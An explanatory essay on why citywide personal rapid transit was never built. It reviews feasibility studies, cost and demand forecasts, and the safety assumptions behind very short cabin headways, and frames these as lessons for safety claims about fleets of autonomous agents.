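# Why Citywide Personal Rapid Transit Was Never Built, and What Its Record Says About Safety Claims for Fleets of Autonomous Agents

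## What personal rapid transit is and how much of it exists

Personal rapid transit (PRT) is public transport in which small driverless cabins, each for one to six people travelling together, run non-stop between any two stations on a network of special guideways. Engineers and planners have proposed it for whole cities since the 1950s, but no city has built such a network. Five short systems of this general kind exist, two of them with vehicles too large to count as PRT, and a sixth stands finished but unopened at an airport in China. The record of PRT therefore consists mainly of unbuilt networks, which limits what anyone can learn from it about safety. It includes no accidents on citywide networks, but also no evidence of how thousands of cabins would behave when moving at once.

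On the full system, a passenger would walk into a station, pick a destination at a panel and step into a waiting cabin. The station would be on a side track, so a stopped cabin would not block the others. The cabin would speed up on the side track, merge with traffic on the main guideway and pass every other station without slowing, turning or going straight at each junction until it reached its stop. The passenger would not have to wait for a scheduled departure or change vehicles, whereas on an ordinary metro line every train stops at every station, and anyone whose trip does not lie along the line has to change.

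Two people arrived at this design in 1953, independently and from different ends of the problem. Donn Fichter, a graduate student in Chicago, started from the passenger. Gourgey (2026), in *Robotaxis almost happened in 1964*, traces his idea to an elevator tipped on its side: a vehicle that comes at the push of a button, keeps no schedule and serves whoever called it. Fichter thought drivers would not leave their cars for public transport unless it offered similar flexibility and much shorter door-to-door times than buses and trains could manage, and he thought only small automatic cars could do that. He called his system Veyar and published it himself in 1964. Each car held one person. Anderson (1996), in *Some Lessons from the History of Personal Rapid Transit (PRT)*, explains why: the lighter the car, the smaller and cheaper the guideway, and the easier it is to fit into a city. (Anderson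 developed a PRT system of his own and says openly that his history is partly subjective.)

Edward Haltom, a Dallas contractor, came to personal rapid transit through the construction costs of a monorail he was hired to build. The stations were on the main line, so each train needed time to stop before the next one arrived, and only 20 to 40 trains an hour could pass any point. To carry enough people at that rate, each train had to hold a hundred or several hundred. Trains that size needed large beams, which were so expensive and bulky that the project failed. Haltom proposed running many small cabins close together under automatic control, on a much lighter structure.

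Forty trains an hour with a hundred people each carry 4,000 people an hour. To match that, full six-seat cabins would have to pass about every five and a half seconds. If cabins carried an average of 1.4 people, which planners later assumed because private cars carry about that many, the gap would shrink to about a second and a quarter. Engineers call this gap the headway, and how short it can safely be is the hardest technical question about PRT.

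Anderson knows of at least half a dozen people who independently reinvented the system, including the planning director of Hartford, Connecticut, and a professor in Oregon who saw how the parts fit together when he looked at a ski lift. That they reached the same idea from different starting points is some evidence that the reasoning is coherent, but not that the system can be built at a price a city will pay.

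### Three classes of automated transit

The idea of personal rapid transit is older than the name. *Report of the Panel on Current Developments in the United States* traces the term's entry into the technical vocabulary to *Tomorrow's Transportation*, a 1968 federal study that Congress had ordered two years earlier. Henderson, Howell and colleagues wrote the 1975 panel report for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical matters, and its definitions are still the clearest way to distinguish similar-looking systems.

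Automated guideway transit carries passengers in driverless vehicles on a roadway of their own. The panel divided it into three classes by how the vehicles move and who shares them. The simplest is shuttle-loop transit, such as an airport people mover, in which each vehicle follows one unvarying path, either back and forth or around a loop. The headway, or time between vehicles, is a minute or more. Group rapid transit (GRT) uses vehicles that typically hold ten to fifty people, on routes that branch, with headways of three seconds to a minute. A GRT vehicle can skip some stations, but passengers have to wait for one that stops at their destination and ride with strangers. PRT vehicles carry one to six people who chose to travel together, with headways under two seconds. Every PRT station is on a side track, and the guideways connect fully wherever they cross.

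PRT uses private cabins because strangers on a large network rarely want to make the same trip. In the panel's example, a traveller going from station 1 to station 99 is very unlikely to meet a stranger going the same way and would wait intolerably long for one. A network of 99 stations allows 9,702 different trips (99 origins times 98 destinations). A network of five allows only 20, so a shared vehicle can fill up with people who all want the same stop. Small systems therefore tend towards GRT, and the argument for PRT becomes strong only at a scale that no one has reached.

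Henderson and colleagues found seventeen automated guideway installations in the United States in 1975, counting those under construction. Fifteen were shuttles and loops, two were group rapid transit (GRT), and none was personal rapid transit (PRT). The panel did not expect PRT to be built in a city soon.

### What runs in 2026

| System | Class | Opened | Length | Stations | Vehicles | Status |
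|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgantown, West Virginia | GRT | 1975 | 14.0 km of guideway | 5 | 67 | Open, August 2026 |
| Rivium ParkShuttle, near Rotterdam | GRT | 1999 | 1.8 km | 5 | 6 | Running, October 2026 |
| Masdar City, Abu Dhabi | PRT | 2010 | 1.5 km | 2 for passengers | 10 | Listed as operating |
| Heathrow Airport, London | PRT | 2011 | 3.8 km | 3 | 21 | Listed as operating |
| Suncheon, South Korea | PRT, but with stations on the main line | 2014 | 4.6 km | 2 | 40 | Listed as operating |
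| Tianfu Airport, Chengdu, China | PRT | Not opened | about 5 km | 3 or 4 | 22 | Built, still closed in 2026 |

The status column is more reliable for the two GRT systems than for the rest. West Virginia University's *Traveling around campus* (2026) announced that the Morgantown system would be open six days a week for the autumn term. Barel's *Van experiment tot vast onderdeel in dagelijks woon-werkverkeer* (2026) reported that the ParkShuttle at Rivium welcomed its millionth passenger on 22 October. Roos's *Autonomous Parkshuttle back in service* recounts that the previous vehicles went out of use in 2019, and that technical setbacks and the pandemic delayed their successors until December 2022. Current lists of working systems still rely on a 2014 count for Masdar, Heathrow and Suncheon, so their figures may be out of date.

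Published counts also disagree, though not by enough to change the picture much. West Virginia University's *WVU celebrates 5 decades of people-moving PRT* (2025), from the operator, gives 67 vehicles at Morgantown. The state's online encyclopedia, in e-WV's *Personal Rapid Transit System*, gives 69, and other lists give 71 or 73, which would fit a fleet that slowly loses cars to age. 2getthere's *Rivium*, the supplier's description of the Dutch line, gives a length of 3.6 km, exactly twice the usual figure, so it probably counts both directions. It also gives 5.4 million passengers, while Barel gives one million. Barel's count presumably starts from the relaunch, since at the 1,550 passengers a day that the operator reports in Transdev's *ParkShuttle Rivium*, the line would reach a million in about two and a half years of working days.

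The working systems all fall short of the idea. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Automated Transit Networks (ATN)* (2014), a review that uses a newer name for PRT, lists seven defining features, including direct trips, service on demand, private vehicles, a reserved guideway and the ability of any vehicle to reach any station on a connected network. It found only five installations in the world that "even begin to embody the full set of operational features", and they are the five working systems in the table. Morgantown has PRT in its name, but its vehicles hold up to twenty people and stop at every station in quiet periods. Rivium's 22-person shuttles keep a schedule at peak times and cross ordinary roads at street level. Suncheon's cabins stop on the main line, which is the arrangement Haltom wanted to get rid of. Masdar has the right cabins but only two passenger stations, so riders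 have no choice of destination. Heathrow comes closest, with four-seat cabins that link a terminal to its car parks.

Excluding the two GRT systems, the world's working PRT consists of seven stations, 71 cabins and about ten kilometres of guideway, in three places. The proposed networks had dozens or hundreds of stations. Heathrow's three stations allow six different trips, while a traveller at station 1 in the OTA panel's hypothetical example could choose from 98 destinations.

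The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit US research organisation, studied PRT from 1968 to 1976. *Fundamentals of Personal Rapid Transit* (Irving, 1978), the book that came out of that work, called its concept "technically feasible, operationally attractive, and economically sound". Money, politics and safety rules stopped most of the projects of that era before they carried a paying passenger. New proposals still appear. *Autonomous transit company proposes elevated network connecting West Palm Beach to airport* (McDermott, July 2026) reports on a plan by Glydways, a Californian company, for an elevated network of self-driving vehicles in Florida.

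### Claims, evidence and fleets

Advocates whose arguments the OTA panel collected in 1975 claimed that automated guideway systems would be safer than vehicles with human drivers, both for passengers and for everyone else. The shuttles at Tampa airport in Florida provided some evidence for this. They had carried about 50 million people in just under four years without an accident that damaged a vehicle, although two passengers suffered significant injuries when the power reversed on a moving car. On a comparable basis, the shuttles' injury rate was well below that of the airport's elevators and escalators.

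But each Tampa vehicle had its own guideway, so no shuttle could hit another even if the controls failed completely. PRT adds the danger of collisions between closely spaced vehicles. The Tampa record therefore supported the claim for shuttles, but for PRT it was an unverified safety claim, one that covers conditions in which nobody has tested the system. The panel seems to have seen the problem, since it followed its list of advantages with a short passage on the need to validate them.

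Safety assurance is evidence, together with independent review, that justifies confidence in a safety claim for a stated use. For example, an elevator's maker tests the brakes, and an independent inspector checks them before the public rides. The approval covers that elevator up to a stated load and does not extend to one in a taller building.

A safety case is such an argument in writing, with evidence attached to each step. Suppose an engineer had to write one for an airport line with 21 cabins. The main claim might be that no cabin will strike another at normal speed. To support it, the engineer would claim that the brakes stop a full cabin on a wet track within a certain distance, that the control system detects a stalled cabin in time, and that every cabin can still stop after a power cut. Test results would support each of these claims, and a reviewer could challenge any of them separately.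 If the operator later wanted 2,000 cabins, the brake tests might still be valid, but the argument about the control system would need new evidence.

A pilot, or demonstration, is a small working installation meant to show that a larger one would work. *Improving Local Transport with Autonomous Shuttles* (2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), describes recent trials of driverless minibuses in two German cities, Mannheim and Friedrichshafen, in a study with more than 1,600 passengers. The researchers wanted to know how reliable the shuttles were in everyday service, how the public took to them and what wider use would require. A trial of that size can answer these questions reasonably well, but it provides very little evidence about rare harm. Even if no one is injured among 1,600 passengers, the true rate could still be one injury per thousand passengers.

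Scaled deployment means routine operation at the size, density and variety of conditions that the original proposal promised. The first plan for Masdar City would have met this definition by banning cars and making PRT the only powered transport inside the city, apart from a light rail line. In 2010 the planners decided not to expand beyond the pilot, and only the two passenger stations remain.

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human direction. A PRT cabin barely qualifies, since the guideway fixes nearly all its actions in advance. A robotaxi, a driverless taxi on public streets, clearly qualifies because it decides when to change lane and judges whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out. Gourgey argues that robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox have in effect built Fichter's system, with existing streets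 in place of the guideway. This is a fair description of the service, but the guideway also kept pedestrians, cyclists and other people's cars out of the way, and a street does not. A program is also an agent if, for example, it is told to repair a fault in a website and works out for itself which files to change. A fleet is many agents of one design working at the same time, usually on shared software.

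## What the feasibility studies calculated and what they assumed

A feasibility study calculates, before a system is built, whether it would work, attract users and pay for itself. The analyst uses a map, a count of the trips people make and figures for the new system, such as its speed and the price of a vehicle, to calculate waiting times, passenger numbers and costs. Most of the vehicle figures for a bus line come from buses already on the road, but analysts had to estimate nearly all of them for PRT because nobody had run such a system.

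### The federal studies of 1966 to 1968

The first large round of calculations came from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which awarded 17 research contracts after Congress ordered a study of new urban transport. *Reflections on the New Systems Study Project*, by the project's director, Merritt, puts the total cost at just under $3 million over 18 months. Merritt writes that HUD was a new department that needed support from city officials, and that it hoped good results would help it keep the transport programmes Washington was about to hand to another department. HUD therefore had some interest in an exciting answer, though that does not make the answer wrong.

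General Research Corporation, a Californian firm with a background in defence and space work, held the most important contract for PRT. It compared new and conventional transit in four cities. Boston represented large cities that relied on public transport, and Houston represented large cities built around the car. Hartford and Tucson, respectively, were their smaller counterparts. According to Anderson's *How to Reduce Congestion* (2018), the team planned PRT guideways for each city and used mainframe computers to estimate how many people would ride.

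*Evolution of Personal Rapid Transit* (Anderson, 2009) reports that the results strongly favoured the new systems. If cities built only conventional transit, congestion kept worsening as population and car use grew, and only personal transit reversed the trend. The summary printed with *Systems Analysis of Urban Transportation* (Scientific American, 1969), the article that made the work famous, says more cautiously that "in certain circumstances" personal transit "may already be more economic" than building subways.

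The team could check its subway figures against working subways, but it had no working PRT system to check its PRT figures against. HUD counted more than 20 proposals for personal transit at the time, most of them little more than concepts. The models also needed a rule for predicting how many drivers would give up their cars for a vehicle they had never seen.

HUD's *Tomorrow's Transportation* (1968), the summary for Congress, described a PRT network with lines a mile or two apart across most of a metropolitan area. Cabins would average 50 to 70 miles an hour on guideways about five feet wide. The cost could fall below ten cents a mile if a line had room for 6,000 riders an hour and enough people used every section of it each day. HUD acknowledged that running cabins close together safely, merging them, and keeping stations supplied with empty ones all needed more research.

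Later projects did not match some of these figures. The first full-scale Japanese system, designed soon after the HUD studies, had a guideway three metres wide, about twice HUD's figure, and Anderson thinks the project failed because the guideway was so bulky. Thirty years after HUD's report, a Stockholm study assumed a cruising speed of 36 kilometres an hour, less than half HUD's lowest average speed.

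HUD also wrote that, on present indications, PRT would be "many times safer than the private automobile", though it admitted in the same passage that nobody could yet answer the safety question precisely. The expectation was reasonable because a guideway removes drivers and cross traffic, but no PRT system was in service to verify it.

HUD thought that the technical problems could be solved and that a prototype could be built and tested in less than ten years for about $250 million. The 17 studies had cost a little over one per cent of that. A city or ministry with a modest budget could always afford another study, which probably explains much of what followed.

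### The Los Angeles plan and the price of a cabin

The Aerospace Corporation took up the questions that HUD had left open. Irving, the vice-president who proposed the work, describes 18 months of paper studies on economics, network layout, control and safety. For the next two years his engineers also tested their ideas for propulsion and control on a one-tenth-scale track. Later they wrote programs to simulate traffic on large networks and estimate ridership.

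The traffic calculation ran in steps. One program described the network, and another found the quickest route between each pair of stations. A third spread the occupied cabins over alternative routes so that no stretch of guideway carried too many. Two more worked out where to send the empty cabins, first finding a plan that met demand and then improving it. Anderson reports that the simulations covered many thousands of cabins, running as little as a sixth of a second apart.

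Aerospace recommended 64,000 cabins for Los Angeles and concluded that the system would be cost-effective. It estimated a price of $10,000 per cabin in volume production, so the fleet would cost $640 million.

OTA examined that price in 1975, in *Major Problems in Automated Guideway Transit*, but had no firm figure of its own, so it estimated by weight. Cars cost one or two dollars a pound and a Boeing 747 about $65, and a PRT cabin would fall somewhere between, probably at $10 to $20. At those rates, a cabin of 2,000 pounds, the weight of the Japanese four-seater, would cost $20,000 to $40,000. The Los Angeles fleet would cost $1.28 billion to $2.56 billion, two to four times Aerospace's figure. A $10,000 cabin would have to weigh between 500 and 1,000 pounds.

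OTA also cited De Leuw Cather, a consulting firm studying small-vehicle systems for Minneapolis and St Paul. Manufacturers had told the firm that the control equipment on board each cabin would alone cost well over $10,000. Even if the rest of a 2,000-pound cabin cost no more per pound than a car, each cabin would cost more than $12,000 to $14,000, and the fleet at least $770 million to $900 million.

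None of these figures came from actual production. OTA's price per pound is a guess between the prices of two very different products, and 64,000 identical cabins might have become cheap to make. Anderson's *Why, After Decades, Has Personal Rapid Transit Not Yet Been Widely Accepted?* (1997) reports that the firm that passed the manufacturers' quotes to OTA had vigorously opposed PRT in favour of conventional rail. In a 1997 preface, Irving wrote that computers and control systems had become cheaper since his book, which supports Aerospace's estimate on that point. He also wrote that guideways were the dominant cost and might have become considerably more expensive.

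OTA estimated that guideways make up 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of an automated system, so an error in the price of cabins changes the total by a smaller percentage. If cabins made up a quarter of the budget, a fourfold increase in their price would raise the total by three-quarters, which is still enough to change a city's decision.

Staffing was at least as uncertain. OTA called the manpower needed to keep a PRT system running safely a major unknown. The automated AIRTRANS system at Dallas/Fort Worth airport needed about 120 maintenance workers for 68 vehicles. At that ratio, 64,000 cabins would need about 113,000 workers. The comparison is rough because PRT cabins would be smaller, though OTA described their control and vehicle equipment as much more sophisticated. Even one worker for every ten cabins would mean 6,400 workers.

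### What a simulation can establish

To simulate a personal rapid transit system, an analyst enters a network, a pattern of trips, a speed, a minimum gap between cabins, a boarding time and perhaps a breakdown rate. The program then calculates how long passengers wait and where queues form. Short queues show that the parts of the design work together given those inputs. Running the program again, or on a bigger network, does not show that real cabins will keep to the gap or that real passengers will board in the time allowed.

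The results can depend heavily on one input, such as the breakdown rate. Suppose each cabin stops on the guideway once in 10,000 hours of running. With 64,000 cabins in motion, Los Angeles would have about six stoppages an hour. If the true rate is once in 1,000 hours, it would have 64. The program can run with either rate, and finding out which is right requires running real cabins for a long time. At the lower rate, ten cabins would have to run nonstop for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, before the first expected breakdown. OTA likewise noted that models can identify the parts of a design that need special attention, but that better reliability in public service also takes careful design, quality control in production, and testing.

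Simulations can rule a design out, since a network that jams under generous assumptions will not work under harsher ones, and they are good for comparing designs. When analysts first simulated a PRT network for the Swedish town of Gävle, nobody had yet described a control system, so they assumed one that fixes each cabin's whole journey in advance. In 1994 they switched to a more flexible method. Capacity rose by 50 per cent, and the plan no longer needed 18 two-level junctions and four kilometres of guideway. The earlier results had depended heavily on a control method assumed as a placeholder.

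### The Swedish city studies

Swedish cities studied PRT more persistently than anyone else. Tegnér, Hunhammar and colleagues (2007) review more than three decades of this work in *PRT in Sweden*. They were not neutral, since they included a vendor and consultants who had carried out several of the studies, but they are candid about the outcome.

| Network studied | What it would carry | Guideway | Stations | Cabins |
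|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg, whole city (1993) | All bus and tram trips and up to 60% of car trips | 728 km | 391 | Up to 17,000 |
| Gävle (1991 to 1994) | 15% of car trips | 77 km | 69 | 900 |
| Linköping (1999) | All bus trips | 82 km | 79 | 590 |
| Sigtuna and Arlanda airport (2000) | All bus trips | 82 km | 87 | 600 |
| University district, Stockholm | 4.6 to 13 million trips a year | About 200 km | 200 | 1,500 |

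The smallest of these fleets is eight times as large as all the PRT cabins now listed as working in the world.

The studies usually tested whether PRT would serve a town better than more buses, a tram line or a new road by adding it as another choice in a standard model of travel demand. In Umeå, a town of 80,000 people, consultants compared PRT with bypass roads, a doubled bus service and a larger automated system. They estimated that PRT would cut the average public transport trip from 62 minutes to 32, raise public transport's share of trips from 8 to 17 per cent and be the only transit option whose benefits exceeded its costs. In central Gothenburg, analysts found that a PRT network with 50 stations would cost the same as a tram loop with 11 and attract 70 per cent more passengers, but the city built the tram loop.

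These results rest on inputs of uneven quality. Analysts had good data on where people lived and worked, but no observations of PRT passengers. In Gävle, the 15 per cent of car trips was an assumption rather than a result. The construction costs in the Stockholm study of 1998 came from three organisations developing PRT systems: Raytheon, SwedeTrack and SkyCab. The study calculated 1.30 kronor of benefit for each krona spent on a demonstration network in the northern suburbs, but only with the lower cost estimate.

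In SkyCab's own study for Sigtuna, 600 cabins would make 4,400 trips in the peak hour. Even with no cabins held in reserve for repairs, that leaves each cabin only about eight minutes per trip to cover boarding, travel, unloading and any empty run to the next passenger.

The most systematic Swedish effort was a research programme at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg from 1994 to 1997. Andreasson (1998), in *PRT*, summarises its findings from engineering, city planning, consumer research and economics. PRT could replace buses and trams but not subways or commuter trains. It could halve public transport travel times, attract 20 to 25 per cent of car trips and perhaps pay for itself in social benefits. The main obstacle would be the appearance of elevated guideways in city streets. Andreasson concluded that the technology was available, but noted that no true PRT system was in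 commercial operation and that guideway design needed more research.

Andreasson's capacity example assumes that enough strangers would share cabins to average two people in each, a habit nobody had observed. With a cabin every two seconds, 1,800 pass each hour. If 30 per cent are empty, 1,260 carry passengers, and the line moves about 2,500 people an hour (he rounds to 2,400). Without sharing, he expected 1.2 to 1.3 people per cabin, as in private cars, which would reduce the total to about 1,600.

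The Swedish Institute for Transport and Communication Analysis, a government agency, reviewed this literature in 2006. It declined to endorse the economic estimates and pointed out that such estimates are hard to make for a system that existed only in test facilities. It also found that municipalities regularly stopped work once they saw how large the initial costs could be.

### EDICT and the problem of the first buyer

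The European Commission tried to move beyond paper studies with EDICT (European Demonstration of Innovative City Transport), which ran from 2002 to late 2004. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the project aimed to assess the technical, environmental, social and economic benefits of PRT in Cardiff, Eindhoven, Huddinge near Stockholm, and Ciampino near Rome. It used ULTra, a British system that already had a test track in Cardiff, so the analysts could work from an existing vehicle, which was unusual for such studies.

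The Huddinge study examined a network of 12 kilometres and 12 stations linking a metro station with Kungens Kurva, a large shopping area. It calculated travel times up to 50 per cent shorter than with conventional transit, three times as many public transport trips as on the existing buses and 8 per cent less car traffic. People were also willing to pay about 80 per cent more for PRT than for a bus. The study lists "traffic-safety" as an advantage but gives no figure for it. For Cardiff, the vendor ultraPRT's own *Cardiff Study* projects that, at a fare of one pound, the first phase would easily cover its running costs and come very close to covering its capital costs.

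No authority in any of the cities ordered a system. Tegnér and colleagues reproduce the project's explanation from a June 2004 report, which attributed the lack of orders to risk. PRT looked much more attractive on paper than conventional public transport, and many authorities were interested, but none had committed to installing it. ULTra had a working test system with two vehicles, which was still far from a public service. A buyer faced the technical risk that the system would perform worse, cost more or take longer than its designers promised, and the political risk of a highly visible failure. However good the developers were, the decision to buy required "a high level of faith in the product".

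Tegnér and colleagues describe the same deadlock, in which a transport authority cannot carry the development risk of an unproven technology and a developer cannot pay for full development without a market. A better feasibility study would not have helped much, because the authorities doubted that the inputs would hold, not that the benefits had been calculated correctly. The first buyer would have had to pay to test those inputs.

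The EDICT team expected that once a PRT system was successfully in public use, a very large number of towns would want one. Heathrow Airport bought ULTra, which has carried passengers there since 2011, but no city has followed. Supporters can fairly argue that three stations at an airport do little to show the benefits of a network, but the forecast was about the effect of a first success, and so far it has not come true.

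### How typical the optimism was

Planners of ordinary transport projects also tend to be too optimistic. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and final costs for 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost on average 45 per cent more than estimated when officials decided to build. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), they found that new rail lines carried on average only about half the passengers forecast. They doubted that honest mistakes could explain this, because honest forecasts should be too low about as often as too high and should improve with experience, and these forecasts did not.

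Errors of that size would have changed the Stockholm result. If costs rise by 45 per cent, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 1.3 to 0.9, and the network costs more than it is worth. If passenger numbers also fall by half, and benefits fall in proportion, the ratio is about 0.45.

The rail projects used familiar technology. The closest evidence for automated systems is sparse, but it shows worse results. OTA found that both GRT systems then built in the United States, at Morgantown and at Dallas/Fort Worth, had gone far over their capital budgets. The Dallas system at first needed three times the planned staff, including 36 station attendants who were not in the original plan. Anderson reports that when Raytheon turned a PRT design from a Chicago study into hardware in the 1990s, the system cost quadrupled. He blames Raytheon's engineers for abandoning the design, which was largely his own,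 but a city would have faced the higher price whether or not he is right.

The rail averages may not apply directly to PRT. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied projects that went ahead, and governments are more likely to build a project when its forecast makes it look better than it is, so forecasts for unbuilt proposals may be less biased. OTA also noted that a cost-benefit analysis can be biased against a new system, because the first installation bears tooling and engineering costs that older systems paid off long ago.

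The proponents' main reply is that critics misread the purpose of the studies. Merritt writes that the federal project was meant to identify ideas worth supporting until there was real data on their performance, cost, safety and reliability, not to provide a blueprint for solving urban transport. Irving said his organisation did not manufacture anything and had gone as far as it should. He hoped government and industry would build on the work with a full-scale test. Tegnér and colleagues believed in PRT but wrote that "it has to be proven", and proposed public pilot lines of 3 to 15 kilometres before any commercial network.

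This defence of the studies is largely right. A calculation that shows large benefits under plausible assumptions is a good reason to spend money on checking those assumptions. It does not justify stronger claims, such as Irving's statement that the work had "demonstrated the technical and economic feasibility of PRT". The claim of economic feasibility depended on a cabin price that no factory had ever met.

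OTA accepted that a test track would give much better information than anyone had, but advised against funding one yet because a proper programme would probably cost well over $50 million. It first wanted further analysis of whether the likely use of PRT justified the expense and whether riders and governments could afford the resulting system. That was prudent with public money, but it stalled PRT development because the analysis needed cost figures that could only come from building hardware.

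In 2006 Vectus, a vendor backed by the Korean steel company Posco, began building a 400-metre track with three vehicles in Uppsala, partly to test the system in snow and ice. Tests on such a track can measure braking distances and winter reliability and give better estimates of cabin costs. Because the track has no commuters, they cannot check a forecast that a quarter of drivers will leave their cars at home.

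## The safe distance between vehicles, the safety claim behind the capacity figures

A network that takes a quarter of drivers off the roads needs guideways that can carry them, and the number of people a guideway can carry depends on how closely one cabin can follow another. If a cabin passes every h seconds, then

people per hour = (3,600 / h) × riders per cabin

With 1.5 riders in each cabin, a two-second headway gives 2,700 people an hour and a half-second headway gives 10,800. Shorter headways also spread the cost of the guideway, the largest part of the total, over more passengers.

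A real line would carry fewer people, because cabins need gaps to merge into and some of them run empty. In *The Capacity of a Personal Rapid Transit System*, Anderson (1997) expected the average rush-hour headway to be about twice the minimum and a third of the cabins to be empty. With those allowances, a line with a half-second minimum carries about 3,600 people an hour, and a line with a two-second minimum carries 900.

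Whether a city needs such short headways depends on how many people ride. Anderson assumed a city of 12,000 people per square mile, which is dense for an American city built around the car, with PRT lines half a mile apart. If half of all vehicle trips moved to PRT and the average trip was five miles, each line would carry 2,250 people in the busiest hour. At his assumed 1.2 riders per cabin, that is 1,875 occupied cabins, or one every 1.9 seconds. Including empty cabins, the average headway falls to 1.3 seconds, which would require a minimum headway of about 0.6 seconds. If PRT attracted only a tenth of trips, a minimum of about three seconds would be enough.

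A town could therefore run a modest PRT line with long headways. The citywide networks in the feasibility studies were meant to take a large share of car trips, which required much shorter headways. Their capacity figures therefore depended on the claim that cabins could safely run that close together.

### Deriving the minimum headway

Suppose two cabins travel along a guideway at the same speed v. Their noses are vh metres apart, so the clear gap between them is vh − L, where L is the length of a cabin. The leader suddenly brakes at a rate b and stops after v²/2b metres. The follower carries on at full speed for a reaction time t, while the control system detects the failure and applies the brakes. It then brakes at a rate a and stops after a total of vt + v²/2a metres. The cabins do not touch if the gap plus the leader's stopping distance is at least as long as the follower's stopping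 distance:

vh − L + v²/2b ≥ vt + v²/2a

Rearranging this and dividing by v gives the minimum headway:

h = L/v + t + (v/2)(1/a − 1/b)

The term L/v is the time a cabin takes to travel its own length. The last term is the cost of the difference in braking, and it disappears if both cabins brake equally hard. (If the follower brakes harder than the leader, the cabins can come closest while they are still moving, and the formula gives too short a headway.)

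Under the brick-wall criterion, a vehicle must be able to stop without a collision even if the one ahead stops instantly, so b is infinite and 1/b is zero. The table is for a cabin 3 metres long travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles an hour), with the follower braking at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity (g).

| How hard the leader brakes | Reaction time | Minimum headway | Clear gap | People per hour at 1.5 riders |
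|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops instantly (brick wall) | 0.5 s | 2.1 s | 24.7 m | 2,600 |
| 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 1.4 s | 15.7 m | 3,900 |
| 5 m/s², the same as the follower | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 6.7 m | 7,500 |
| 5 m/s², the same as the follower | 0.28 s | 0.5 s | 3.7 m | 10,800 |

The half-second headway that many designers proposed gives four times the capacity of the brick-wall headway with the same guideway, cabins and speed. The entire difference comes from assuming that the following cabin reacts in less than 0.3 seconds and that a failing cabin never slows down faster than the one behind it can.

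Changing the speed does not remove the need for these assumptions. Under the brick-wall criterion, a slow cabin takes longer to clear its own length and a fast one takes longer to stop. The headway is shortest when the speed is the square root of 2aL, here about 20 kilometres an hour, and even then it is 1.6 seconds.

### What government analysts calculated

*Analysis of Position Error Headway Protection* (Whitten, 1975), a study by the Alden company for the US Department of Transportation, used a computer program to calculate the safe headway at each point on a guideway for two kinds of failure. In one, a cabin stops unexpectedly and the next cabin runs into it. In the other, a cabin goes too fast and hits the one in front. With the technology of the time, the calculated headway was about five seconds on a main guideway at 30 miles an hour. That allows 720 cabins an hour, or 1,080 people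 at 1.5 riders per cabin. On the ramp where cabins slow down for a station, the headway was 16 seconds, because a cabin that fails to slow there quickly catches up with the one in front.

Whitten's five-second result assumed that the failed cabin would stop at 1 g, slightly more than locked wheels could produce on level track, rather than instantly, as the brick-wall criterion requires. He called an instant stop "completely conservative" and thought it hard to devise a sequence of events that would cause one. The headway was long mainly because he assumed standing passengers, who would fall over if their cabin braked at much more than a quarter of g. With those braking rates, the formula above gives about 2.3 seconds without any reaction time. The remaining 2.7 seconds or so cover detecting the failure, applying the brakes gradually and allowing for measurement errors. His system detected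 a stopped cabin only when it failed to reach the next sensor.

With seated passengers and equipment that Whitten considered feasible but beyond the state of the art, the main-line headway fell to 2.5 seconds, which allowed 2,160 people an hour. He added up the worst value of every factor, so most real situations would have had some margin, but he left out double failures and objects on the track.

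MacKinnon (1975), an analyst at the Department of Transportation, reached a similar conclusion in *High capacity personal rapid transit system developments*, which compared five programmes that aimed for very short headways. MacKinnon called automatic operation at headways of one second or less "a major technical problem", but said a combination of design approaches could solve it.

In its report of the same year, *Major Problems in Automated Guideway Transit*, OTA wrote that the brick-wall safety criterion "must be replaced" for headways of a fraction of a second, because in some situations a cabin would not be able to stop before hitting the one in front. OTA thought passengers might be very safe in controlled collisions between crashworthy vehicles, or might be significantly less safe than on ordinary public transport. Nobody had yet done the crash studies that could settle the question.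 OTA also said developers still had to demonstrate that they could control cabins at headways of 0.5 to 2 seconds.

### The argument for dropping the rule

PRT designers had a good physical argument against the brick-wall criterion. In Irving's example, a cabin travelling at 40 miles an hour can brake at 0.7 g after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the criterion requires it to stay 27 metres behind the cabin in front. But a cabin whose wheels lock slides for more than 23 metres, so the follower needs less than 4 metres of clear space if it can brake equally hard. The other 23 metres of the required gap guard against an instantaneous stop, which a mechanical failure does not cause.

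Anderson traces the rule to railways, where trains stop on the main line and engineers commonly leave at least two stopping distances between them. He points out that if a train stops instantly, the people on board are already dead, so the distance to the next train cannot help them. PRT stations are on side tracks and the guideway is closed to other traffic, so he argues that designers should make a sudden stop practically impossible instead of spacing the cabins to survive one.

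The Aerospace design shows how much this approach demands. A failing cabin would measure its own deceleration and report it to a computer beside the track. If the cabin could still roll, the next one would nudge up against it and push it to a siding. If it could not, the follower would brake about 15 per cent harder than the failed cabin, starting within 0.2 seconds. The gap first shrinks, then grows again once the follower is the slower of the two. The most it shrinks by is

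abt² / 2(a − b)

If the leading cabin decelerates at 0.7 g as it slides, that distance is about 1.1 metres, so Irving planned for gaps of 1.5 metres. With cabins 3 metres long, the headway is half a second at 20 miles an hour and a sixth of a second at 60. The Aerospace simulations of junctions used a line speed of 20 miles an hour.

Small changes in the inputs use up the margin. If the delay is 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2, the follower closes by 2.4 metres and hits the leader. If it brakes only 5 per cent harder than the leader, instead of 15, it closes by 2.9 metres at 60 miles an hour and also hits it. Ordinary brakes could not provide the extra 15 per cent, because the follower's tyres cannot be relied on to grip better than the leader's sliding tyres. Aerospace solved this on paper with a linear electric motor, which pushes against magnets in the guideway and can slow a cabin without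 relying on its wheels.

Irving's rule was that no single failure should cause a collision, but two failures together still could. If a cabin's wheels locked and the cabin could not report it, sensors on the guideway would have to detect that it was late. In his example, the cabin behind starts braking up to 1.33 seconds after the failure and can hit the stopping cabin at a relative speed of about 9 metres per second, or 33 kilometres an hour. He considered this combination of failures extremely unlikely and suggested that designers might leave out the backup sensors, because false alarms would stop traffic.

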